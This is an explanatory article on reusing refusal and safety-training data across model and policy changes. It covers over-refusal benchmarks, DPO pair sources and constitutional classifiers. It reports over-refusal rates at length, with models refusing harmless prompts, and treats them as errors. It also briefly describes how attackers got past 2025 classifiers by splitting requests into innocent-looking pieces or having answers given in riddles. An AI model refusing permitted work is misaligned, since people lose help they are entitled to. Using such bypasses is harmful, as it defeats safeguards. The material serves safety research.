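OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match, and now judges a response by whether it would make harm materially easier to carry out. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not specific help with stealing a car. If a user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model refuses even when the information is general.

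An older training example might pair "What methods do car thieves use most?" with "Sorry, but I can't help with that." The prompt and a label that files it under crime are still useful, but the decision to refuse and the response are now wrong. If the user had announced a plan to steal a particular car, refusing would still be right, but the response would need a reason and a safe alternative. In Kim and Kim's terms, the stock statement is obsolete, but a well-written rationale may survive.

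Some old examples of compliance are obsolete too. OpenAI's o3, trained the earlier way, gave full technical details for igniting fireworks material from a distance because nothing in the question suggested bad intent, but it refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the details even when asked the first question, and suggested consulting safety standards and professional suppliers. A developer who reuses an old set therefore can't delete the refusals and keep the rest.

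The reward used in training works against the old responses as well. For each response, one model scores safety $s$ and another scores helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

With invented scores for helpfulness multiplied by safety, a bare refusal that is perfectly safe but barely helpful gets $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$. A safe overview gets $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$, and full instructions for a crime get $1 \times 0 = 0$. The bare refusal, which is the target answer in an older refusal set, is therefore close to the worst safe answer under the new scheme.

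Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90% of responses safe with the new approach and 87% with the old one. The reviewers found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old model's in 30%. However, an automated grader found that the new model gave slightly more unsafe responses to malicious requests about wrongdoing. The experiment didn't mix old refusal examples into the new training, so how much damage they would do is unknown. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research, beyond OpenAI's, on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

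Old prompts are easier to reuse than old responses. In the first stage of OpenAI's training, a model reads each prompt with the current policy and writes a new answer, and a second model discards answers that break the policy. A company that has kept its prompts can repeat this whenever the policy changes. It would have to replace the most answers in a set chosen by uncertainty. Under the old rule, a model had to either comply fully or refuse, so it was probably least certain about requests with unclear intent, and the right answer has changed most for those requests.

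## Refusal data: boundary prompts and the responses paired with them

A refusal set can become less useful even if the policy behind it stays the same. Suppose a company kept 5,000 prompts that its old assistant refused about half the time, each with the response the company trained it to give. The company could train its new assistant on the whole set, or keep only the prompts and have the new assistant write fresh responses for people or a guard model to check. The old prompts are less useful if the new assistant already handles most of them correctly, and the old responses are less useful if it learns poorly from another model's wording.

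No published study appears to have measured either loss on a refusal set chosen using an earlier model's uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from experiments that moved prompts from one model to another, or kept the prompts and changed the source of the responses.

### Prompts near one model's refusal boundary

RASS, the selection method in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, looks for harmless prompts that a particular model is likely to refuse. A language model writes harmful prompts and rewrites each one into five that sound risky but are acceptable, and a filter removes any that are still harmful. RASS then ranks the rest using the target model's internal representation of each prompt, a list of numbers taken from the model's last layer and reduced to a few dimensions:

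1. The researchers collect 120 harmless prompts per language that several models refuse, and a set of harmful prompts for comparison.
2. They subtract the average representation of the harmful prompts from that of the refused harmless ones. This gives a direction, $v$, that leads from harmful prompts towards harmless ones that models tend to refuse.
3. They score each candidate prompt by how closely its own displacement from the harmful prompts follows that direction.
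4. They keep the prompts with the highest scores.

The score is a cosine:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\big(g(x)-g_{\text{harm}}\big)\cdot v}{\lVert g(x)-g_{\text{harm}}\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the reduced representation of prompt $x$ and $g_{\text{harm}}$ is that of a harmful reference prompt. The model only has to process each prompt once, whereas estimating a refusal probability from 50 sampled replies means generating and judging all 50. But a cosine doesn't measure distance, so a prompt well past the boundary can score as high as one on it.

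The researchers merged the selections for several models into one test set and measured how often eight models refused its English prompts.

| Model | Refused before selection (%) | Refused after selection (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.7 | 32.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.6 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 1.3 | 2.4 |
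| Baichuan2 13B | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 1.5 | 4.3 |

Merging the selections makes this an imprecise test of transfer, because the results don't show which model's prompts caused which refusals. Still, the refusal rate rose for every model, including Baichuan2 and ChatGLM3, which were not used to choose the reference prompts in step 1. But those two answered over 95% of the selected prompts, so most of the set would have been of little use for training them against over-refusal. The boundary also varies by language within a single model. Llama 2 7B refused 61% of the English prompts but only 1% to 16% of those in Chinese, Italian, French and Japanese.

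RASS also compares training on its selected prompts with training on random ones, which is unusual for refusal data. On about 1,000 difficult harmless prompts, Llama 2 refused 76.5% before extra training, 75.1% after training on prompts drawn at random from the filtered pool, and 73.8% after training on the prompts RASS selected for it. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 52.3%, 50.8% and 49.5%. Selection roughly doubled the improvement, but only to less than three percentage points. RASS reports no test of either model trained on the other's selection, although both selections were available.

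### Harmless prompts that several models refuse

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ORFUZZ*, tested prompts found with one model on other models, but only to see whether they caused refusals. Their software repeatedly rewrites harmless prompts and keeps the versions that a target model refuses on safety grounds. A judge model, trained on ratings from 20 people, decides whether each prompt is harmless and whether the target refused it. They ran the software on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 mini and Qwen2.5 7B, then gave each model's prompts to the other four.

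Prompts found with Phi-3.5 and Mistral caused refusals at fairly high rates in most of the other models. Those found with Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 transferred less well. Differences in caution could explain this. In a separate test using harmless tasks that contained alarming phrases, raters found that Llama-3.1 wrongly refused 87% of the tasks and Gemma-2 55%, compared with 31% for Phi-3.5 and 27% for Mistral. A cautious model will probably refuse a prompt that a permissive one refuses, but a very cautious model also refuses many prompts that the others answer. If that is right, many of a company's old boundary prompts would become obsolete if it replaced an over-cautious assistant with a more permissive one. More of them would stay useful if it made the opposite change.

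Zhang and colleagues then built a test set from the 1,855 prompts that at least three of the five models had refused. Ten models refused 63.6% of these on average. The selection rule guarantees much of this apparent transfer, because the original five models make up half of the ten and, if their refusals are repeatable, must refuse at least 60% of the set on average. The other five were two more Qwen2.5 models and three models that DeepSeek had built from Qwen and Llama, so the test included no new model family. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions each refused 71% and the 3-billion version refused 51%.

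Without such a filter, the models' wrong refusals rarely overlapped. In the raters' sample of harmless prompts from two older test sets, only nine prompts were wrongly refused by three or more of the five models, and none by all five. A boundary set chosen with one model will therefore contain many prompts that are useful mainly for that model.

A harmless prompt that a new assistant refuses isn't necessarily a good training example for it, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train any model on their prompts. The refusal is an error, but correcting it also requires a good response to the prompt, and the correction might make the assistant more willing to answer similar harmful requests. A prompt that the assistant already answers may still be worth including, because it can keep the assistant from refusing harmless requests after training on new refusal examples. Bartolo and colleagues' questions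 remained useful for training after they had become an easier test, and old refusal prompts might too.

People disagree about these prompts too. The raters split evenly on whether it is harmful to ask how to make a convincing replica of a university degree as a prop. They also rated as harmful about half of the supposedly harmless prompts they saw from OR-Bench, a widely used over-refusal test. A developer who inherits boundary prompts should expect to disagree with some of the labels.

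### Pairs with opposite intent

López-Ávila and colleagues define the boundary by what prompts mean instead of by a model's scores. Their example is a Qwen3-8B assistant that should refuse to write political propaganda but still answer factual questions about the same election. A generator writes a harmful paraphrase of each harmful prompt and a harmless prompt on the same topic. The researchers added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to a training set of refusals, then tested the model on 1,539 other pairs.

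The model's refusal rate fell from 32.9% to 4.2% on the harmless half and from 91.9% to 87.7% on the harmful half. It wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and answered 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often each kind of prompt comes up and how much damage a harmful answer does. The test compares training with and without the counterparts, so part of the improvement could come simply from having more harmless examples. The researchers had not finished checking the training and test prompts for near-duplicates.

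These pairs were not chosen using Qwen3-8B's uncertainty, so there is less reason to expect them to lose their usefulness when another model replaces it, though a policy change could still make them outdated. However, they were tested only with Qwen3-8B, so their value to a different model is still unknown.

### Preference pairs from different sources

The best evidence on responses comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on prompts that each have a preferred response and a rejected one. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model.

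Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, kept the same 10,000 safety prompts throughout and changed only the responses. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model first learned from 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples, then went through DPO on one of seven sets of pairs:

- **Self-generated:** the model writes several responses, and a reward model, which scores responses, picks the best as preferred and the worst as rejected.
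- **Original pairs:** both responses come from the existing dataset, whose makers generated them with older Alpaca models and had people choose between them.
- **Six-model pool:** all six models respond, and the reward model picks the best and worst.
- **Eleven-model pool:** GPT-4o and four larger open models join the six.
- **GPT-4o and own:** GPT-4o writes the preferred response, and the model being trained writes the rejected one.
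- **Larger model and own:** a larger open model writes the preferred response instead.
- **Original and own:** the preferred response comes from the existing dataset, and the model being trained writes the rejected one.

The researchers then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. The table shows the percentage that got a 5, with the average over the six models in the last column.

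| Pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Eleven-model pool | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Six-model pool | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o and own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger model and own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
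| Original and own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

Self-generated pairs gave the best result on all six models. Gaps of a few points, such as 27 against 30 on Qwen2, could easily be chance with only 100 requests, but the gap between 14% and 54% is far too large to be chance. In the matching experiment with general-purpose prompts, the source of the responses hardly affected general ability, as measured by five standard tests.

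A second measure, which counts a harmful request as successful whenever the response lacks a stock refusal phrase, gives a different result. The eleven-model pool did best on five of the models and tied with self-generated pairs on Llama 3.1. The measure is crude, since a model can respond safely to a harmful request without saying "I cannot". But the results suggest that the two kinds of training produce different styles of response, and a developer who wants explicit refusals might not choose the self-generated pairs.

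Training on the original pairs is the closest test here of reusing an old preference set whole. The original pairs did worse than fresh self-generated pairs, at 26% against 14%, but far better than the pairs in the last row, which kept the old preferred responses and replaced the rejected ones with the new model's own. A developer who replaces only half of each pair may therefore end up worse off than one who changes nothing. The comparison slightly favors the original pairs, because the models' earlier safety training had already exposed them to the style of the same dataset.

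Wang, Chen and colleagues think the mixed pairs fail because they offer a shortcut. DPO's loss on one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Once $m$ reaches 5, the loss is 0.007 and further training on the pair barely changes the model. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response, the model can reach that loss by favouring GPT-4o's style without learning anything about harm.

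The training curves fit this account. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps with GPT-4o's responses, but fell slowly with self-generated pairs. A linear classifier could also distinguish GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but it often confused the two responses in a self-generated pair.

However, the researchers could not find the feature behind the shortcut. The original mixed pairs gave a 51% rate of harmful responses. The rate was 49% when they matched the lengths of the two responses, 60% when they removed formatting differences, and 53% when they matched how relevant the responses were to the prompt. None of these changes helped much. The lowest rates came from pairs whose responses differed moderately, not from pairs whose responses were very hard to tell apart.

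RASS's training test used the "GPT-4o and own" pairing, which may be one reason its gains were small. However, RASS's test measured over-refusal, while the test discussed here measured harmful responses.

### Fresh responses to old prompts

In two other experiments, researchers took prompts from SafeChain, a public set, and replaced its responses, which a stronger model had written, with responses from the model they were training. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *THINKSAFE* for several reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When a prompt was harmful, the researchers told the model so and instructed it to refuse. They kept the responses that Llama Guard 3 rated safe, removed the extra instruction from the prompts, and trained the model on the result.

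The table gives a combined score for two sizes of Qwen3. The score is the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Model | Before training | SafeChain's responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.2 | 45.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.3 | 37.6 | 17.4 |

Training on the stored responses left the larger of these two models slightly worse than no training. It also made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 worse, raising its score from 22.6 to 31.6, where lower is better. Training on the fresh responses sharply lowered both models' scores.

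Some of the difference probably comes from the content of the responses, because Lee and colleagues' instruction produces outright refusals and SafeChain's responses may contain fewer of them. Models trained on SafeChain almost never refused harmless prompts, which is consistent with this. Llama Guard 3 also seems to have both filtered the training responses and judged the finished models, which would favour the self-generated set.

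Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer a model's own responses. Let $p$ be the model's distribution of responses to a prompt before training, and let $\alpha$ be the chance that one of them passes the safety filter. For any source $r$ whose responses all pass,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=-\ln\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and $p^{+}$ is the model's own distribution with the failing responses removed. The first term is how far the model must move to become safer. If half of the model's responses pass the filter, this term is 0.69 regardless of who writes the training data. The second term is zero only if the training responses follow $p^{+}$.

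Training on responses that an old assistant wrote and filtered therefore causes no extra shift from earlier behaviour in that assistant, but it does in a successor that writes differently. Using a teacher of the same size doesn't avoid the problem, since the formula doesn't include size. Lee and colleagues caution that this shift alone doesn't determine how well the model performs. Their own method also causes some extra shift, because telling the model to refuse changes what it writes.

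López-Ávila and colleagues made a tighter comparison, using only harmless prompts. They paired about 5,000 SafeChain prompts with either the stored responses or Qwen3-8B's own, keeping nearly all the prompts the same, and added the same refusal examples to each version. The trained model refused 38 of 250 harmless test prompts (15.2%) with the stored responses and 13 (5.2%) with its own. With a second set of refusal examples, the rate fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. Harmful responses became slightly more common. A guard model had checked Qwen3-8B's responses but not the stored ones, which may explain part of the drop in refusals.

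This experiment is the best support among these for keeping prompts and regenerating responses. It covers the half of a refusal set that teaches a model when to comply, and it changes little except the response.

### Stored responses that helped several models

Stored responses can be useful to other models. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built one fixed set that improved several models. They gathered 40,961 harmful requests from 18 sources and had DeepSeek-R1 write a chain of reasoning and an answer for each, given the relevant safety policy. GPT-4o scored the results on three criteria, and only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000, keeping a range of harms and sources.

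They trained five models on this one set. The share of safe responses rose from 35.8% to 90.3% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 45.4% to 93.3% for one with 7 billion, and from 55.7% to 94.6% for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. Reasoning ability fell by only about 1% on average.

DeepSeek had trained all five models on R1's output, so they were more alike than their names suggest and already wrote somewhat like R1, the model that produced the responses. Wang, Tu and colleagues also found that ordinary language models, which don't reason at length before answering, were less compatible with the data.

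Lee and colleagues report how the same 1,000 examples work on Qwen3, which belongs to neither group. The combined score improved from 48.2 to 41.9 for the smallest model, from 35.3 to 25.6 for the next and from 22.6 to 20.4 for the 4-billion-parameter one. The stored responses still helped, though the two smaller models improved more with their own. The stored responses also increased over-refusal. The smallest model refused 5.2% of harmless test prompts before training, 22.4% after training on STAR-1 and 6.4% after training on its own responses.

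Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) provide a more awkward counterexample in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, because they used the kind of pair that did worst in *More is Less*. They trained two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with DPO. The preferred responses came from one shared collection written by Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, and the rejected ones were each model's own unsafe responses. After training, the attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 percentage points on topics and attack styles that the training data didn't include.

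The results may conflict because the two groups started with different models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used finished assistants that their makers had already trained with DPO, whereas Wang, Chen and colleagues did all the earlier fine-tuning themselves. A finished assistant may need to change only slightly to refuse more, and even learning a shortcut could be enough. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues didn't try self-generated pairs, so their result shows that borrowed responses can work, but not that they work as well as self-generated ones.

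The effect varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B became safer than the nine-times-larger Qwen2.5 72B after 1,000 training examples. Most of the gains came within the first 2,000 examples, except for Qwen2.5 7B, which improved steadily with more data. Llama 3.1 70B ended up the safest of the four, but with about 4,000 examples it refused more than 20% of each of two sets of harmless prompts. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of one set and up to 70% of the other, while Qwen2.5 72B stayed stable even with 100,000. An amount of refusal data that suited one assistant could easily be too much for its replacement, regardless of who wrote the responses.

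Keeping the prompts and regenerating the responses is therefore a sensible default, but the evidence doesn't show that it is always best. Stored responses are most likely to stay useful when the new assistant already writes like the model that produced them. They are easy to test, since the developer already has them and can compare them with new ones on a few thousand prompts.

### Prompts that disappear when responses are regenerated

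Regenerating responses can also change which prompts remain in the set. López-Ávila and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to refuse 40,293 harmful political prompts, with one attempt per prompt. A guard model accepted only clear refusals. Qwen3-8B produced no acceptable refusal for 8,009 prompts (19.88%), which a standard pipeline would have dropped without warning.

A set chosen by uncertainty already lacks the harmful prompts that the old assistant confidently answered. Regenerating the responses would also remove the harmful prompts that the new assistant answers even when told not to, and these are probably among the most valuable for that reason.

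The researchers tried two repairs. Retrying with progressively firmer instructions cut the failures to 79, or 0.20%. The other attached a general refusal, borrowed from a different prompt, to each failure. This takes very little effort, but the response never mentions the request. López-Ávila and colleagues don't claim that either repair produces a better model, so the value of the recovered prompts remains unproven.

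Self-generated refusals alone don't prevent over-refusal, either. After training on the retried set with no harmless examples, Qwen3-8B refused 84.8% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.5%, and its harmful responses on general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless test prompts, up from 2%. A developer who regenerates a refusal set has to regenerate the answers to harmless prompts too.

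Rewording stored refusals takes less work than generating new ones. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the new model restate each stored refusal in its own words. No prompt is lost for lack of a refusal, because the model always has one to reword. But rewording keeps the old decision, so it would also preserve bare refusals that a developer now wants to replace with safe-completions.

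Other methods replace the prompts too. *PolicyAlign* (2026) generates harmful prompts from a written safety policy and ranks them by how much the model's response changes when the policy is in its context. It then trains the model on its own responses to behave as if the policy were always there. The ranking depends on the model, so the same policy would produce a different selection for a later model.

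In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the safety training from four small models, then compared two ways of restoring it. New prompts and responses made for each model improved safety more than a fixed set of about 70,000 human-labelled pairs, even with as little as an eleventh of the data. Because they changed the prompts and responses together, we can't tell how much each change contributed.

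## Ways to collect data that later models can use

A developer who expects to replace a model can prepare while still collecting labels. The table compares five ways to do this. "Reasoning only" means that no published study appears to have tested the practice by training a later model on the resulting data.

| Practice | How it could help a later model | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a random share of the pool | Gives every prompt some chance of a label and provides a baseline | Most of these labels go to easy, harmless prompts | Reasoning only |
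| Mix uncertainty with diversity | Spreads labels over more subjects | A little extra computing | Transfer experiments on BERT-sized text classifiers |
| Select with several kinds of model | Relies less on one model's boundary | Scoring the pool several times | Experiments on images and instruction data |
| Keep the pool and the selection probabilities | Lets a later model choose again | Storage, privacy and some new labels | Reasoning only |
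| Keep written rules and generate examples from them | Lets the developer rebuild the set when policies or models change | Writing rules, then generating and checking text | Anthropic's repeated use, without a comparison against an old set |

A random sample of prompts contains few rare attacks, but it works well for measuring false alarms. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, 1,000 random harmless ones are enough to estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The company can also train the next guard on the random sample.

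The best evidence for selecting diverse data is still Jelenić and colleagues' finding that sets chosen by BADGE rarely did worse than random ones after a change of model. Two image studies also support it. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) scores images once with a separate network and reports that the same scores worked for several architectures. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selects images by the visual concepts they contain, and its performance fell much less than that of several rival methods when a different architecture was trained on the same selection. Both studies aim to shrink image training sets, which is a different problem from finding rare attacks in unlabelled text.

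### Choosing for an unknown successor

In *Active Learning for Text Classification with Reusability*, Hu, Mac Namee and Delany (2015) looked for the best acquisition model when nobody knows which classifier will use the labels. They used seven collections of 1,000 to 2,000 texts, each split equally between two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The classifiers were naive Bayes, an SVM and k-nearest neighbours, which labels a text based on the five most similar labelled texts. Each classifier started from the same ten labelled texts and selected more by uncertainty, up to a budget of 500 labels. The researchers then trained all three classifiers on every selection and on randomly chosen texts, and compared accuracy over the whole run.

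In 17 of the 21 combinations of classifier and dataset, the classifier did best with texts it had selected itself. All four exceptions involved k-nearest neighbours, which did best with random texts in two of them.

In the full scores, classifiers did better with their own selections than with random texts in 19 of 21 cases, but did better with another classifier's selections in only 21 of 42. Selections transferred between Naive Bayes and the SVM beat random texts in 11 of 14 cases, while transfers to or from k-nearest neighbours did so in only 10 of 28. Hu and colleagues suggest that k-nearest neighbours benefits from different examples because it compares texts directly instead of learning a general rule.

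They recommend selecting with an SVM when the later model is unknown. The SVM had the best average rank of the four sources, 2.02, compared with 2.24 for naive Bayes, 2.83 for k-nearest neighbours and 2.90 for random choice. That average includes cases where the SVM selected texts for itself, but it also did best when selecting for other models. The texts it chose beat random ones in 9 of 14 transfers, compared with 6 of 14 each for naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. However, the SVM took 15 to 22 times as long as naive Bayes to select 500 texts.

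The developer of a guard can't apply this advice directly, because the models likely to replace it are all large transformers and harmful prompts are much rarer than either class in these collections. Hu and colleagues suggested that selecting data with a group of classifiers might reduce the problem, but didn't test this.

### Selecting with many models at once

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot Active Learning Based on Lewis Weight Sampling for Multiple Deep Models*, chose one labelled set for 50 image networks. Their method favours images that are unusual for at least one network. It measures this with a leverage score:

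$$\tau_i^{(j)}=a_i^\top\left(A_j^\top A_j\right)^{-1}a_i$$

Here $A_j$ is a table of the features that network $j$ computes for every image in the pool, and $a_i$ is the row for image $i$. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the other images' features are a poor guide to this one's. In the main experiments, the selection works as follows:

1. The researchers train every network on the same 3,000 random labelled images.
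2. They calculate each unlabelled image's score for every network and keep the highest.
3. They divide that score by the sum of the highest scores over the pool, which gives the image's probability of selection on each draw.
4. They draw images until the labelling budget runs out.
5. They train every network on the labelled images, giving more weight to those that had a lower probability.

Suppose an image scores 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30 for three networks, and the highest scores of all the images in the pool add up to 600. The image's highest score is 0.30, so each draw picks it with a probability of 0.30/600, or 0.0005.

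The number of labels needed grows with the sum of the highest scores. If entirely different images were unusual for each of 50 networks, that sum could be 50 times as large as for one network, and sharing a set would save no labels. On all 11 datasets, the sum grew very slowly as the researchers added networks. Largely the same images were therefore unusual for the different networks, even though the networks' accuracy varied widely.

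The theory can also cover a network that took no part in the selection. If each image's score for the new network is at most twice its highest score among the original 50 networks, doubling the number of draws gives the new network the same guarantee. But the guarantee applies only to a final layer trained on fixed features, and a developer can't check the condition until the new network exists.

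On eight classification datasets, the new method was usually about as accurate as DIAM, Tang and Huang's earlier method, which retrains all the networks after every batch. It took 5 to 13 hours of GPU time, compared with 45 to 121 for DIAM and 4 to 8 for random selection. Among simpler ways of combining the networks, choosing the images with the highest average entropy was about as good as random selection. Choosing those on which the networks disagreed most was the worst method tested, possibly because it picked some classes far more often than others.

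So adding more models isn't enough to make a selection reusable. Huang and colleagues also tested their selection on the same 50 networks that supplied the scores, all from one architecture-search project. A developer would learn more from a test on networks that weren't used to make the selection.

*Foundation Model Insights and a Multi-Model Approach* (2025) comes closer to that test. It used several large pretrained image models to select pet photographs for a small network, MobileNet-V3. This selection beat five methods that chose photographs using MobileNet-V3's own architecture. For language models, *Learning Multi-Indicator Weights for Data Selection* (2026) averaged signals from Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to choose training data. Each model did slightly worse than with data chosen for it alone, but the results were more consistent across the three.

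### Keeping the pool

Many developers could keep the prompts they didn't label. Suppose a new guard scores the old pool of a million prompts, and 1,500 of its 5,000 most uncertain prompts already have labels. The developer would then pay for 3,500 labels instead of 5,000 to label the new guard's selection. If the developer had kept only the labelled set, it would have to collect a new pool, and it could no longer tell whether a difference came from the selection or from changes in traffic.

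Scoring a large pool takes time, but the developer doesn't have to rescore everything in every round. Tsvigun and colleagues noticed that the set of examples a model is most certain about changes little from one round to the next. They therefore rescore the examples the model was least certain about and only a small random sample of the others. A new guard would still have to score the whole pool at least once, because its predecessor's confident predictions may be wrong.

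For each label, the developer should record the selection probability, the acquisition model's version and the policy in force. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) classifies Portuguese legal communications using labels that follow from fixed written rules. Each version of the rules has a hash, a short code that changes whenever anyone edits the text. A safety team could hash its policy in the same way and attach the code to every label to find the labels that need review after a policy change.

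Recorded probabilities may not help much in training, since weighting examples by them rarely improved neural networks. They are more useful for measuring how well a guard works. Privacy is probably the main obstacle to keeping the pool, because logged prompts contain users' words, which a company may have promised to delete.

### Generating examples from written rules

A developer can also keep the rules that define harm and use them to generate new examples when the model changes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to train classifiers that guard against requests for help with chemical weapons and similar threats. The rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list forbidden and permitted topics, such as buying restricted chemicals and explaining school chemistry, respectively, in the chemical-weapons version.

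The procedure has several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes prompts covering every category in the rules.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless responses to those prompts.
3. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
4. Software varies the surviving text by translating it, rewording it and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
5. The developers add ordinary harmless prompts and responses from a separate collection, then train the classifiers.

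An early version also used attacks invented by a language model, but the researchers left these out of the chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels less reliable. Generated data therefore still need checking, even though nobody labels each example by hand.

The chemical-weapons classifiers stopped over 95% of jailbreak attempts that they had not trained on, compared with 14% for the assistant without them. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Including data generated from the permitted topics improved the classifiers' ability to catch attacks by more than 40%, with false alarms held to a fixed limit.

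Developers can also use the rules to apply lessons from one classifier to the next. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found harmless topics that a classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the permitted list and retrained, which reduced false alarms. A later classifier can then learn from many new examples of a difficult topic, not only from the few prompts that the old one had trouble with.

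In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with newer models. They trained one classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another from a model about a third its size. They then used a quarter of the training data to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations of the assistant it protects, here Claude Sonnet 4. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one. They had replaced the original labels with another classifier's probabilities, but the original labels worked about as well.

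This is good evidence that one generated set can train very different guards. It doesn't show that regenerating the set for each new model is worthwhile, because Cunningham and colleagues report no comparison between old and new examples generated from the same rules. They also don't compare the generated data with human-labelled data chosen by uncertainty.

Good rules can't anticipate every attack. Attackers got past the 2025 classifiers by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the assistant answer in riddles that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the prompt and response together. Training such a classifier requires both, so companies should store whole conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest adding data that look more like real traffic. A developer could take these data from a random share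 of the pool.

Other developers have adopted the approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) fixes its rules before generating any text and uses them to write harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) extends this rule-based approach to an assistant's responses.

### A test for each change of model

A developer who has kept the pool can find out directly whether an old selected set still helps. The test trains the new model separately on three sets of equal size:

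- the old selected set
- a random set from the same pool
- a set that the new model selects from that pool

Comparing the old selection with the random set shows whether it still helps, and comparing it with the new model's own selection shows whether new labels might help. All three sets need labels under the current policy, or the developer won't be able to tell an outdated policy from a poor selection. For refusal data, the developer should also produce the responses the same way for all three sets, so that only the choice of prompts differs.

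*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) includes part of such a test. Mistral 7B solved 42.7% of a set of school maths problems after training on random data, but 39.7% and 39.6% after training on two selections made with Qwen3 4B. This suggests that reuse failed, though the researchers used a single random seed for the selections. They also didn't train Mistral on its own selection in this comparison, so the result can't show whether the selection method would have helped Mistral at all.

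Researchers need several training runs because chance affects both the selection and the training. In the NVIDIA experiment on random subsets, guards trained on different sets of 500 examples had F1 scores with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. With five runs per set, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about one point from that variation alone. At 2,500 examples, the standard deviation was only 0.4 points, and the standard error would be about 0.25 points.

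The developer also has to look beyond overall accuracy, which can hide failures on rare harmful prompts. *Mind the Tail* reports results for a method that selects images a network learns and then forgets during training. On a set of bird photographs, switching architectures while keeping the same selected images raised overall accuracy from 73.8% to 75.7%, but lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group of photographs from 31.6% to 3.9%.

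### How many test examples are enough?

Suppose the developer scores two guards on the same 1,500 test prompts, and on 10% of them one guard is right and the other wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{1500}}\approx 0.008$$

or 0.8 percentage points. If one guard alone is right on 90 of the 150 disputed prompts and the other on 60, their accuracy differs by two points, about two and a half standard errors. A one-point difference would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 4,000 prompts.

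Recall, the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches, is harder to measure. With 200 harmful test prompts and a recall of 85%, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{200}}\approx 0.025$$

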